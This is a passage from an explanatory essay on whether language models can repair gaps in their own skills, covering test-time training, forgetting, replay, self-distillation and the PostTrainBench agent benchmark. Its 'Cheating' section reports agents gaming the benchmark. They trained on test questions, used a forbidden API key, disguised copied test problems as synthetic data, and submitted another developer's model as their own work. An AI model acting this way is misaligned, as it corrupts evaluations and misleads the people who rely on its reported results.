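where $R$ is the score. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the best attempts count. Suppose eight of ten attempts score 1.0, one scores 1.4 and the best scores 1.5. Measured against the average, as in ordinary training, the best attempt gets 1.3 times the weight of the runner-up. With $\beta = 20$, it gets about 40 times the weight.

| Problem | Best human result | Previous best AI result | TTT-Discover |
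|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Program for an A100 processor (microseconds) | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| Program for an H100 processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 is the first AI result listed | 0.71 |

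These improvements vary greatly in size. The A100 program takes less than half the previous time, while the contest score is 0.01% above the best human score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they report every problem they attempted and that experts or organisers reviewed the solutions. A run cost about $500, or 2 cents per attempt.

It is less certain how much the weight updates added. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran a search with fixed weights and the same number of attempts, but its long prompts often filled the context window before the model could finish. *CURIO* (2026), a later system that uses TTT-Discover as a baseline, treats learning and searching with fixed weights as complementary.

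This is the strongest case for practice at test time, but the goal was one excellent solution, and the model didn't have to get better at the next problem. People also chose each problem and wrote its scoring rule. For an ordinary gap in a model's skill at office work, designing a score that rises steadily with quality may be harder than collecting examples.

### Does training add ability or bring it out?

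A pass-or-fail reward teaches nothing while every attempt fails, so rare successes matter a great deal. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, it has only about a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts ($1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 0.062$). If it practises on 1,000 such problems with 64 attempts each, about 940 will produce only failures. It would need 693 attempts at a problem for an even chance of at least one success. Partial scores help because they can distinguish between failed attempts.

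Yue and colleagues used the same measure in 2025 to argue that reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability that a model already has. Their trained models did better than the original ones with a single attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time before training, then solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Training would raise its average success rate with one attempt from 2% to 45%, but lower its average with 256 attempts from over 99% to 50%.

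ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, challenged this conclusion. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including logic puzzles, and tried to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On tasks the original already did well, the trained model sometimes solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found.

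In later replies, researchers disagreed about what success over many attempts measures. Wen and colleagues noted that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, trained models stayed ahead. Guessing can matter on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so 256 guesses have a 23% chance of including the answer. Wu and colleagues, however, found that training added some rare correct solutions but usually removed more.

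A finite test also can't prove that the original model had no ability. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. If training raises that to 90%, Yue's side can call it sharpening an existing skill and ProRL's side can call it a new one, but the difference matters little to someone who needs the task done.

The dispute matters less for closing gaps than for creating entirely new abilities. A model with a gap usually has related abilities already, so sharpening those may often be enough. Sharpening will fail when practice almost never produces a success. The model then needs easier problems first, or a worked solution from elsewhere.

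### Learning from a model's own text

Researchers also use "model collapse" for a different danger, which can arise without any reward. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. The text deteriorated over the generations, and rare content disappeared first. Suppose a feature appears in one document in a thousand. A sample of 1,000 documents will miss it 37% of the time. When that happens, a model trained only on the sample is unlikely to produce the feature, so the next model has even less chance to learn it.

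Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on throwing away the earlier data. They kept the original human data and added each generation's text to it. Language models then did not deteriorate in the same way. They also worked out the case of linear regression. Let $E$ be the error after training on the original data. After $n$ generations, the error is

$$nE \ \text{ if new data replaces old}, \qquad \text{at most } \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64\,E \ \text{ if all data stays}$$

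When each generation's data replaces the old data, every generation adds the full amount of noise. But when the data accumulates, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of it and adds noise in proportion to $1/i^2$. The $1/i^2$ terms never sum to more than $\pi^2/6$, so the total noise stays bounded.

Keeping real data is therefore a good defence for a model that trains on its own text, and it is easy for the model's developer to do. A customer who fine-tunes a released model usually doesn't have its pretraining data but can mix in other human text. But human text doesn't correct a bad reward, and wouldn't by itself stop a model from earning full marks by answering "0" to every question. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far findings about model collapse apply to reinforcement learning.

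### Tasks that a model cannot repeat

To learn a task, a model needs many attempts at it as well as a reliable way to check each one. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls tasks that allow mass repetition "grindable". His main evidence that this matters is computer use, where he says models have improved much more slowly than at programming and mathematics, even though software can easily check whether an order went through or a tax form arrived. He accepts other causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, but thinks people underrate the difficulty of repeating these tasks many times.

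A court case also ends in a clear verdict, but nobody can copy a case for repeated practice the way they can copy a website. TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at each problem. A lawyer who argued 50 cases a year would need 512 years to argue that many, and every case would be different.

The verdict also depends on the facts, the judge and the opponent. Suppose a new style of argument raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Even an improvement that large would take nearly 400 cases argued in each style to detect reliably by the usual statistical standards. And you still couldn't tell from a verdict which of a hundred decisions made the difference.

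Running a business is harder still, because the market may have changed by the time the result is known, so even a correct lesson may be out of date. Patel concludes that a model in such fields has to learn from very few examples, as people do. He notes that reinforcement learning researchers regard environments that change and cannot be reset as an open problem.

A company whose model worked on thousands of cases at once could collect verdicts much faster than any lawyer, if its clients agreed to share them. It could also train the model on parts of the job that allow repetition. Software can check that every precedent in a brief exists, and the model can rehearse an argument repeatedly before another model that plays the judge. But this rehearsal, like practice with a simulated client, would still need real verdicts to correct it.

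## Keeping the skill, and whether it spreads

A model that practises one task can get worse at others, because all its skills share the same weights. A model that closed its own gaps would have to avoid losing the skills it had gained earlier. It would need to practise far fewer tasks if practising each one also improved its performance on related ones.

### Why new training damages old skills

A gradient step for a new task changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the error on an old task then changes by

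$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Practising the new task also improves the old one if the two gradients point in similar directions, makes it worse if they point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect on it if they are perpendicular.

Suppose a tiny model computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights equal to 1. Its old task is to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), which it already does correctly. Its new task is to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on the new task raises $w_1$ to 3, so the model now answers 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but this training doesn't change $w_2$ because $x_2$ is 0 in the new input.

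Researchers often measure forgetting by backward transfer. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$, in a sequence of $N$ tasks. Then

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i<N} (a_{i,N} - a_{i,i})$$

A score of −10 means that accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 10 points between when the model learned each one and the end of the sequence. A model that learned little can't forget much, so the score is only informative alongside final accuracy. The score also doesn't cover skills outside the sequence, which researchers check with general benchmarks before and after training.

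Learning through notes has a similar problem. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested agents that learn by revising prompts or storing experience, and no method learned new groups of tasks well without getting worse at others. Rules an agent wrote for one workflow interfered with later workflows that needed different rules. Agents that retrieved separate notes avoided overwriting but sometimes retrieved a note for the wrong workflow.

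### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Researchers test for forgetting by retesting the network on the first task after it has trained on the last one, and they test for plasticity by measuring how well it learns the last task.

Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of photograph apart. A standard network's accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model achieves. Many of the network's units stopped responding to any input, and its weights grew large. The researchers kept networks able to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least useful units to random starting values.

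These were not large language models, and language-model experiments usually cover far fewer tasks, so nobody knows how soon a model that repaired thousands of its own gaps would run into this problem. Starting a new LoRA for each gap might avoid it, since the new weights would not have been trained on earlier gaps.

### Mixing in old material

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. In the tiny model, adding the old input (1, 1) with its answer would push $w_2$ towards −1.

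Replaying a few examples from earlier tasks can greatly reduce forgetting. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on eight tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples of each. Plain fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-7B a backward transfer (the average change in scores on earlier tasks after training on later ones) of −13.9. Adding old examples equal to 1% of the new data improved this to −4.3. Using the model's own best answers to the old questions, instead of the original answers, improved it to −2.3.

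These results need an independent check, because the reported scores for plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B differ by exactly 0.40 points on five of the eight tasks, a pattern that separately trained models are unlikely to produce. Still, a few examples could plausibly be enough. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that ten examples could restore a model's old answer format, so some apparent forgetting may be a loss of that format rather than of the skill.

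Another form of replay uses the previous version of the model as a teacher. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction following, one after another, using a specialised teacher model for each. At each stage, the model also attempted old prompts, and training moved its answers towards those of its previous version. Without replay, the final average was 6.2 points below that of a model trained on all five areas at once, and replay closed 5.8 points of that gap.

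However, the number of replay steps grows quickly as areas are added. Qiu used seven replay steps per earlier area at each stage, for a total of 70 over five areas. For $n$ areas the total is $7n(n-1)/2$, or 34,650 steps for a hundred. Sharing a fixed replay budget among the old areas takes fewer steps but closed only 3.8 points. The larger budget also lowered the score on the newest area. In both experiments, someone had to keep prompts from the old tasks, so any skill left out of those prompts had no direct protection.

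### Keeping new weights apart

If every repaired skill has its own LoRA, learning one cannot overwrite another, and switching the LoRAs off restores the original model. But the system then has to choose the right LoRA for each request, and a task may need several skills at once. According to Transformer, a LoRA works for small changes but not for adapting a model to a very different subject.

Training one LoRA on a whole sequence of tasks doesn't offer the same protection. In *TRACE* (2026), a study of continual fine-tuning, a single LoRA had a higher average score than training all the weights in sequence for LLaMA3-8B (46.3% against 27.5%), but a lower one for LLaMA2-7B (21.6% against 26.3%).

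*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) describes a compromise in which each task gets a new LoRA, and a penalty during training keeps its directions close to perpendicular to those of earlier LoRAs so that all of them can stay active. A layer with 4,096 inputs has room for at most 512 fully perpendicular LoRAs of rank 8.

Developers can also train a separate model for each skill and merge their weights. Qiu merged the five specialised models with TIES, a method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall. Merging all five together at the end produced a model that scored more than 3 points higher than any version trained in sequence. But when Qiu merged them one at a time, the resulting model was judged safe on only 19.6% of a set of harmful prompts. All five were trained from the same starting model,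 which makes merging unusually easy.

A more selective method changes only a few weights in a single model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. The method updates only the slots that the new material activates much more than ordinary pretraining text does. After the model learned new facts this way, its score on an older set of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for a LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. It learned the new facts equally well in all three cases. The method needs an architecture with this kind of memory. The tests covered only facts, so they don't show whether the method can store a skill such as planning several moves ahead.

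### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on other people's answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter model and many settings. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on the new task while its scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost the same. When fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, the model got worse at old skills.

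The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's outputs on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big], \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In a small experiment with images, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. For language models, it explained 71%.

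An example shows why a model's own attempts keep this distance small. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, an equally correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training keeps only its correct attempts, it moves towards 86% A and 14% B. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$. If an expert's examples always use B, the model has to move to 100% B, a divergence of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$. Both versions answer perfectly, but the second has moved more than six times as far. (This measures the divergence in the reverse direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.)

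Reinforcement learning limits forgetting only by keeping the network close to its existing behavior. In the image experiment, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The same reasoning suggests that closing a harder gap puts more of a model's other skills at risk, if forgetting increases with divergence from the original model. If the original succeeds at a task with probability $s$, a version that always succeeds must have a divergence of at least $-\log s$ from it. This minimum is 0.69 when $s$ is 50%, but 6.9 when $s$ is 0.1%.

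In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel offers another explanation, that reinforcement learning protects old knowledge because it changes very few weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that so few weights changed because of the number format they used. In a 16-bit format, rounding erased many small changes. With 32-bit numbers, the same training changed weights throughout the model and performed just as well.

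### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks a model has only an example of good work. Self-distillation turns the example into feedback on the model's own attempts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use two copies of one model. The student sees only the question $x$, while the teacher also has a demonstration $c$ in its context. Training reduces

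$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

The student writes an attempt $y$, and at each token the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give every possible next token. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's. Suppose the student gives a diagonal move in Sotala's tile puzzle a probability of 40%. A teacher with a legal solution in its context might give it 2%, so training would strongly discourage the move. Almost nothing changes where the two copies already agree. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so that the teacher's probabilities also reflect what the student has learned. The researchers got the best results with the divergence taken in the opposite direction,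 from teacher to student.

The table shows scores in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The score for old skills is the model's average on six general benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training.

| New task | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Old skills, plain fine-tuning | Old skills, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
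| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Plain fine-tuning on science weakened the model's older skills, and more than half of that loss came from one instruction-following benchmark, where the score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%. The researchers also trained one model on all three tasks in sequence. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, but with plain fine-tuning, its performance on each task dropped once training moved on.

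Self-distillation works only if the demonstration makes the teacher better. On tool use, the demonstration raised the teacher's success rate from 42% to 100%. A 3-billion-parameter model learned too little from its context, so self-distillation did worse than plain fine-tuning. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it did seven points better. Even strong models often misapply documents in their context, so for some gaps the teacher will perform little better than the student. Self-distillation also struggled to change a model's whole way of answering, such as teaching it to write out its reasoning. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning and four times as long.

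These experiments began with good demonstrations, and GPT-4o wrote the ones for science. A model closing its own skill gap would have to find or produce such examples. Patel would use the context that builds up over a week of successful work, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave learning from user conversations and flawed demonstrations to future research.

### Later tests

Later experiments support the method's main advantage but make it look less dependable. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,200 training runs with two models and five tasks. When both methods had learned the new task equally well, most versions of self-distillation kept more old skill than plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning still reached the highest score on most new tasks, but it lost 3 to 21 points of old skill in doing so.

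Two of the tasks contradicted what the models already did. In one, the model had to do arithmetic in base nine without being told the base. The student's own attempts were less useful there because they stayed close to ordinary arithmetic. Training on the teacher's attempts raised the gain on the contradictory tasks by a median of eight points and barely changed forgetting. This weakens the idea that only the student's own attempts protect old skills, although the teacher was the same model and its answers may have stayed fairly close to the student's.

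Results for sequences of tasks are mixed:

- **Two tasks.** In *iSDFT* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned tool use and then science. With ordinary self-distillation, tool use fell from 51.5% to 47.4% at its lowest point during the science stage.
- **Four tasks.** *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) used the method to restore a skill after the damage was done. A science score that had fallen to 59.8% recovered to 75.1%, compared with 72.8% using replay.
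- **Eight tasks.** Chen, Zhu and colleagues report a backward transfer of only −1.0 for self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B. But its final score on summarising meetings was 27.8, against 59.7 with replay, so it may have forgotten little there because it had learned little.

The clearest failure involves SDPO, a related method whose teacher has feedback or a correct solution in its context. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO had raised the model's AIME score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO had raised it to 44.7%. After the last stage, the SDPO model's AIME score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version of SDPO with a faster-moving teacher collapsed completely after the third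 stage. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

Wang and colleagues found that SDPO changed the model's weights and answers much more than GRPO did. A teacher given one solution pulls the student towards that solution's wording and style, even when other answers would be equally good. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that how far training moves a model matters, and it shows that a model trained on its own attempts can still move far. Averaging the weights from before and after the mathematics stage recovered some of the lost skill but reduced the gain in mathematics.

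### How far a repaired skill reaches

Practice on one task helps another when their gradients point the same way. The overlap that lets a skill spread also causes forgetting, so training a separate LoRA for each gap prevents both the forgetting and the spread.

The lowest grade of success, passing the practised items, may be mostly memory. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured this with their knights-and-knaves puzzles by changing one detail so that the answer changed too. Their memorisation score is

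$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

where Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves and CR is the share of those it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 30 of those 90 after the change, the score is $0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.6$. Fine-tuned models scored high on this measure, but they also got better at puzzles with more or fewer speakers than the ones they had practised, which is evidence of the middle grade, mastery of the task family.

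Practising a type of test can also make a model look more capable in general than it is. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared dozens of models on general-knowledge questions and grade-school mathematics. Models released after November 2023 did better than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. But when they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each kind of test, without using the test questions, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of what looked like progress in general ability was apparently better preparation for these tests.

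For self-repair, this result means that a higher score after practice is weak evidence of general ability, even if none of the test questions leaked. But it also shows that a moderate amount of practice can bring an older model up to the level of newer ones on a whole family of questions, and someone who needs that task done may not care about anything else.

The evidence is mixed for the highest grade, improvement on related tasks. Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that improved in mathematics did not improve much elsewhere. In a controlled comparison, however, training a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning improved its performance in other areas, while fine-tuning it on worked solutions often reduced that performance. The table gives scores, in per cent, from Wang and colleagues' single-subject runs with GRPO.

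| Practised subject | AIME | Science | Tool use | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 56.4 | 81.6 |
| Mathematics | 44.7 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 60.7 | 80.8 |
| Science | 35.0 | 59.1 | 48.7 | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| Tool use | 38.6 | 49.1 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 77.4 |
| Programming | 33.5 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 57.8 | 81.9 |

Practising mathematics helped with programming, and practising science helped with logic puzzles, but practising tool use made the model worse at logic puzzles. The model that practised mathematics gained an average of 1.7 points across eight tests outside mathematics, compared with 12 on AIME. The subjects that benefited would have been hard to predict.

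SDPO sometimes produced much larger transfer. Practising science raised the AIME score to 55.6%, almost as high as practising mathematics did, and practising tool use raised it to 47.7%. Similar gains from such different subjects suggest that training changed a general habit, perhaps how the model lays out or finishes an answer, more than it taught mathematics. But one version that practised science gained 22 points on questions like those it had practised and lost nearly 6 on GPQA, another science test. Wang and colleagues suspect that tasks moderately similar to the practised one are most at risk, because they are close enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit.

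So a repaired skill can spread, but nobody can yet count on it to fix neighbouring gaps, and it may open one.

### Patching without end

The main objection to self-repair is that a model could keep closing gaps in its skills without ever becoming general. Sotala's diagnosis of weak generalisation and Chollet's definition of intelligence both lead to this objection. A model that needs a new training run for each unfamiliar situation always gains the skill after it was needed, which doesn't help in situations that occur only once, such as an emergency.

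The reply is that users need a model to do their work, whether or not it counts as general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks language models would be transformational even if they stayed near their current level, without continual learning. If a model could also repair a gap in its skills overnight, a user whose task failed would wait a day for a fix instead of waiting for the next release. Copies of the model could then share the repair, so each gap would need fixing only once.

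How much these repairs help depends partly on how often each kind of failure occurs. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and the $k$-th most common occurs in proportion to $1/k$. Repairing the 100 most common would prevent 53% of all failures, and repairing the 1,000 most common would prevent 76%. Preventing the remaining 24% would take another 9,000 repairs, most of them for problems that any one user rarely meets. Fast patching could therefore make a model much more useful within months and still leave it with surprising failures for years. If the rare failures are also the serious ones, as they may be in medicine or law, the average improvement would overstate the benefit.

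Forgetting also limits patching. On tool use and medical questions, self-distillation lowered scores on old skills by only about 0.1 points per task. If these losses added up, a hundred repairs would reduce scores by 10 points. The losses might instead cancel out or grow faster, but the experiments above covered at most eight language tasks in sequence, too few to show which. Keeping each repair in its own LoRA would avoid the loss but also prevent repairs from building on each other.

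Repairing individual gaps might eventually give a model a more general ability. Patel says developers are betting on a version of this by training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, hoping that general problem-solving will emerge. Task variety had this effect in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, but the gaps in a language model's skills may have much less in common than those tasks did. One test is whether the thousandth repair takes less practice than the first. If it does, the model is learning how to learn, and the objection is much weaker. If not, Sotala's diagnosis holds, and self-repair is worthwhile only for gaps that come up often enough to justify the practice.

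## Agents that run the whole training process

Most of the systems described so far automate one or two parts of self-repair, such as inventing problems or judging attempts. In some newer experiments, an agent receives a model and a goal, and has to find data, choose a training method, run it, test the result and try again. These experiments come closest to testing all six premises together, but in all of them the agent trains a model other than itself.

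### Ten hours on one graphics processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely used test of this kind. It measures how well an agent can carry out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The agent receives one of four small models that have had only pretraining (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B) and has to improve its performance on one of seven benchmarks. The agent has internet access and 10 hours on a single H100 processor, but the researchers give it no training data, starter code or suggested method.

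The agent is not allowed to train on the test questions, change the evaluation software or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

Four models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. To combine the results, Rank and colleagues weight benchmark $i$ by

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

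where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the untrained models and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the average score of the versions that the models' own developers tuned. With these weights, an agent that closes the whole distance between the two on any one benchmark earns the same amount, about 6.2 points. The untrained models score 7.5 overall and the developers' versions score 51.1.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Before this training, Gemma solved none of the first 20 problems. Claude searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval's functions. It then started training Gemma on 203,178 examples. The command timed out after almost six hours, with the training 38% complete.

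One bad estimate of training time had used up more than half the budget. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a training run. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs that file because it also handles images, downloaded it, and measured a score of 28.7%. A last round on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in agent fees, plus up to $30 for the processor.

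### How far the scores have risen

Scores have climbed with each generation of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1. Opus 4.6 led the first results in March 2026 with 23.2. In July, the benchmark's team released a version with stronger protection against cheating. The two versions seem comparable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6 on the first and 22.0 on the second.

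*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 33.84 for Opus 4.8 on the newer version, while *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.90. Gao and colleagues describe a rule that replaces any result below the untrained model's score with that score, which may explain the difference. *TrainExplorer* also reports 36.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.02 for its own system, which guides the open model GLM-5.2.

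The table gives average scores in per cent across the four small models.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by *TrainExplorer* | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
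| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

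The second column of scores shows that the untrained models reached 18.1 when given a few examples in the prompt. Only five of the 22 agents in the March table beat that. The leading agent's advantage came from function calling, in which a model has to produce an exactly formatted command. The other six benchmarks together contributed 17.5 points to its weighted average, slightly less than the 18.0 they contributed for the untrained models with examples.

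Much of the early gain therefore probably came from formatting answers correctly. Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA before training, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often failed to put its answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to get from 7.5 to around 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. *TrainExplorer*'s result is well above 30, and 32 of its 39 points come from the six benchmarks other than function calling, so the later agents are probably teaching the models more than that. They have closed about a third of the gap on competition mathematics, where correct formatting helps least.

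In a few cases, agents have already trained a model to a higher score than its developer did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's tuned version. An agent also brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for the version Hugging Face had trained for tool use. On GPQA, one agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%.

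Official post-training can take thousands of processor hours, so these results are impressive for a ten-hour budget. But the developers were building assistants that could chat, program and refuse dangerous requests in several languages, while the agents trained models for one benchmark at a time. The test doesn't measure what else a model can do after this training. Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with existing answers, the method that damaged old skills most in the forgetting experiments. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning on checked attempts. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after fine-tuning first.

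### Cheating

The 89% on function calling comes from an agent that often broke the rules on the same benchmark. The BFCL test questions are online in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on that file for three of the four small models. The judge apparently cleared the Gemma run, since a flagged run would have received the untrained model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

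That case may have been a misunderstanding, but others were clearly deliberate, or at least left a written record. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code about overfitting to GPQA. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a file of supposedly synthetic examples, and once changed only the function names, by adding "_custom". After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B and wrote in the script that its own training had produced garbage.

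GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rules in a different way. It had an OpenAI key for running the evaluation, and about two and a half hours into a run it noted that using the key to generate training data was forbidden. At around hour seven, after hours of garbled results, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in its context window by then.

In an audit of newly added agents, the judge flagged contaminated data 23 times across five agents. Twelve of those flags were for Opus 4.6, over 84 runs. Because Opus 4.6 also scored highest, Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general trend is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second without a single flag, and MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 both cheated while scoring close to the untrained models.

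In one kind of violation, Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data aimed at those failures. A model that repairs itself is supposed to study its failures and practise on similar cases. It counts as cheating here because the failures came from the test that would produce the final score, so a high score would be weak evidence of how well the model would do on other questions.

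Even agents that obey the rules can overfit, because they can run the full benchmark as often as time allows and submit the version that scores best. Suppose ten versions of a model would each solve 10% of AIME-style problems in the long run. On the 30 questions of one exam, the best of the ten would solve about 19% on average, if their results were independent. A final evaluation of the chosen version removes the luck of a single attempt, but it uses the same questions, so a version that happens to do well on those questions keeps its advantage.

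### Expertise built into the tools

A plain command-line agent has a shell, a web search and whatever it remembers from pretraining. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, found that such agents make mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid, such as formatting conversations in a way the model doesn't expect. They wrote down what engineers know as a set of instructions, scripts and rules for four stages of the work:

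- **Data.** The agent has to read the benchmark's evaluation script before deciding on a format, and check the examples for duplicates, garbage and leaked test questions.
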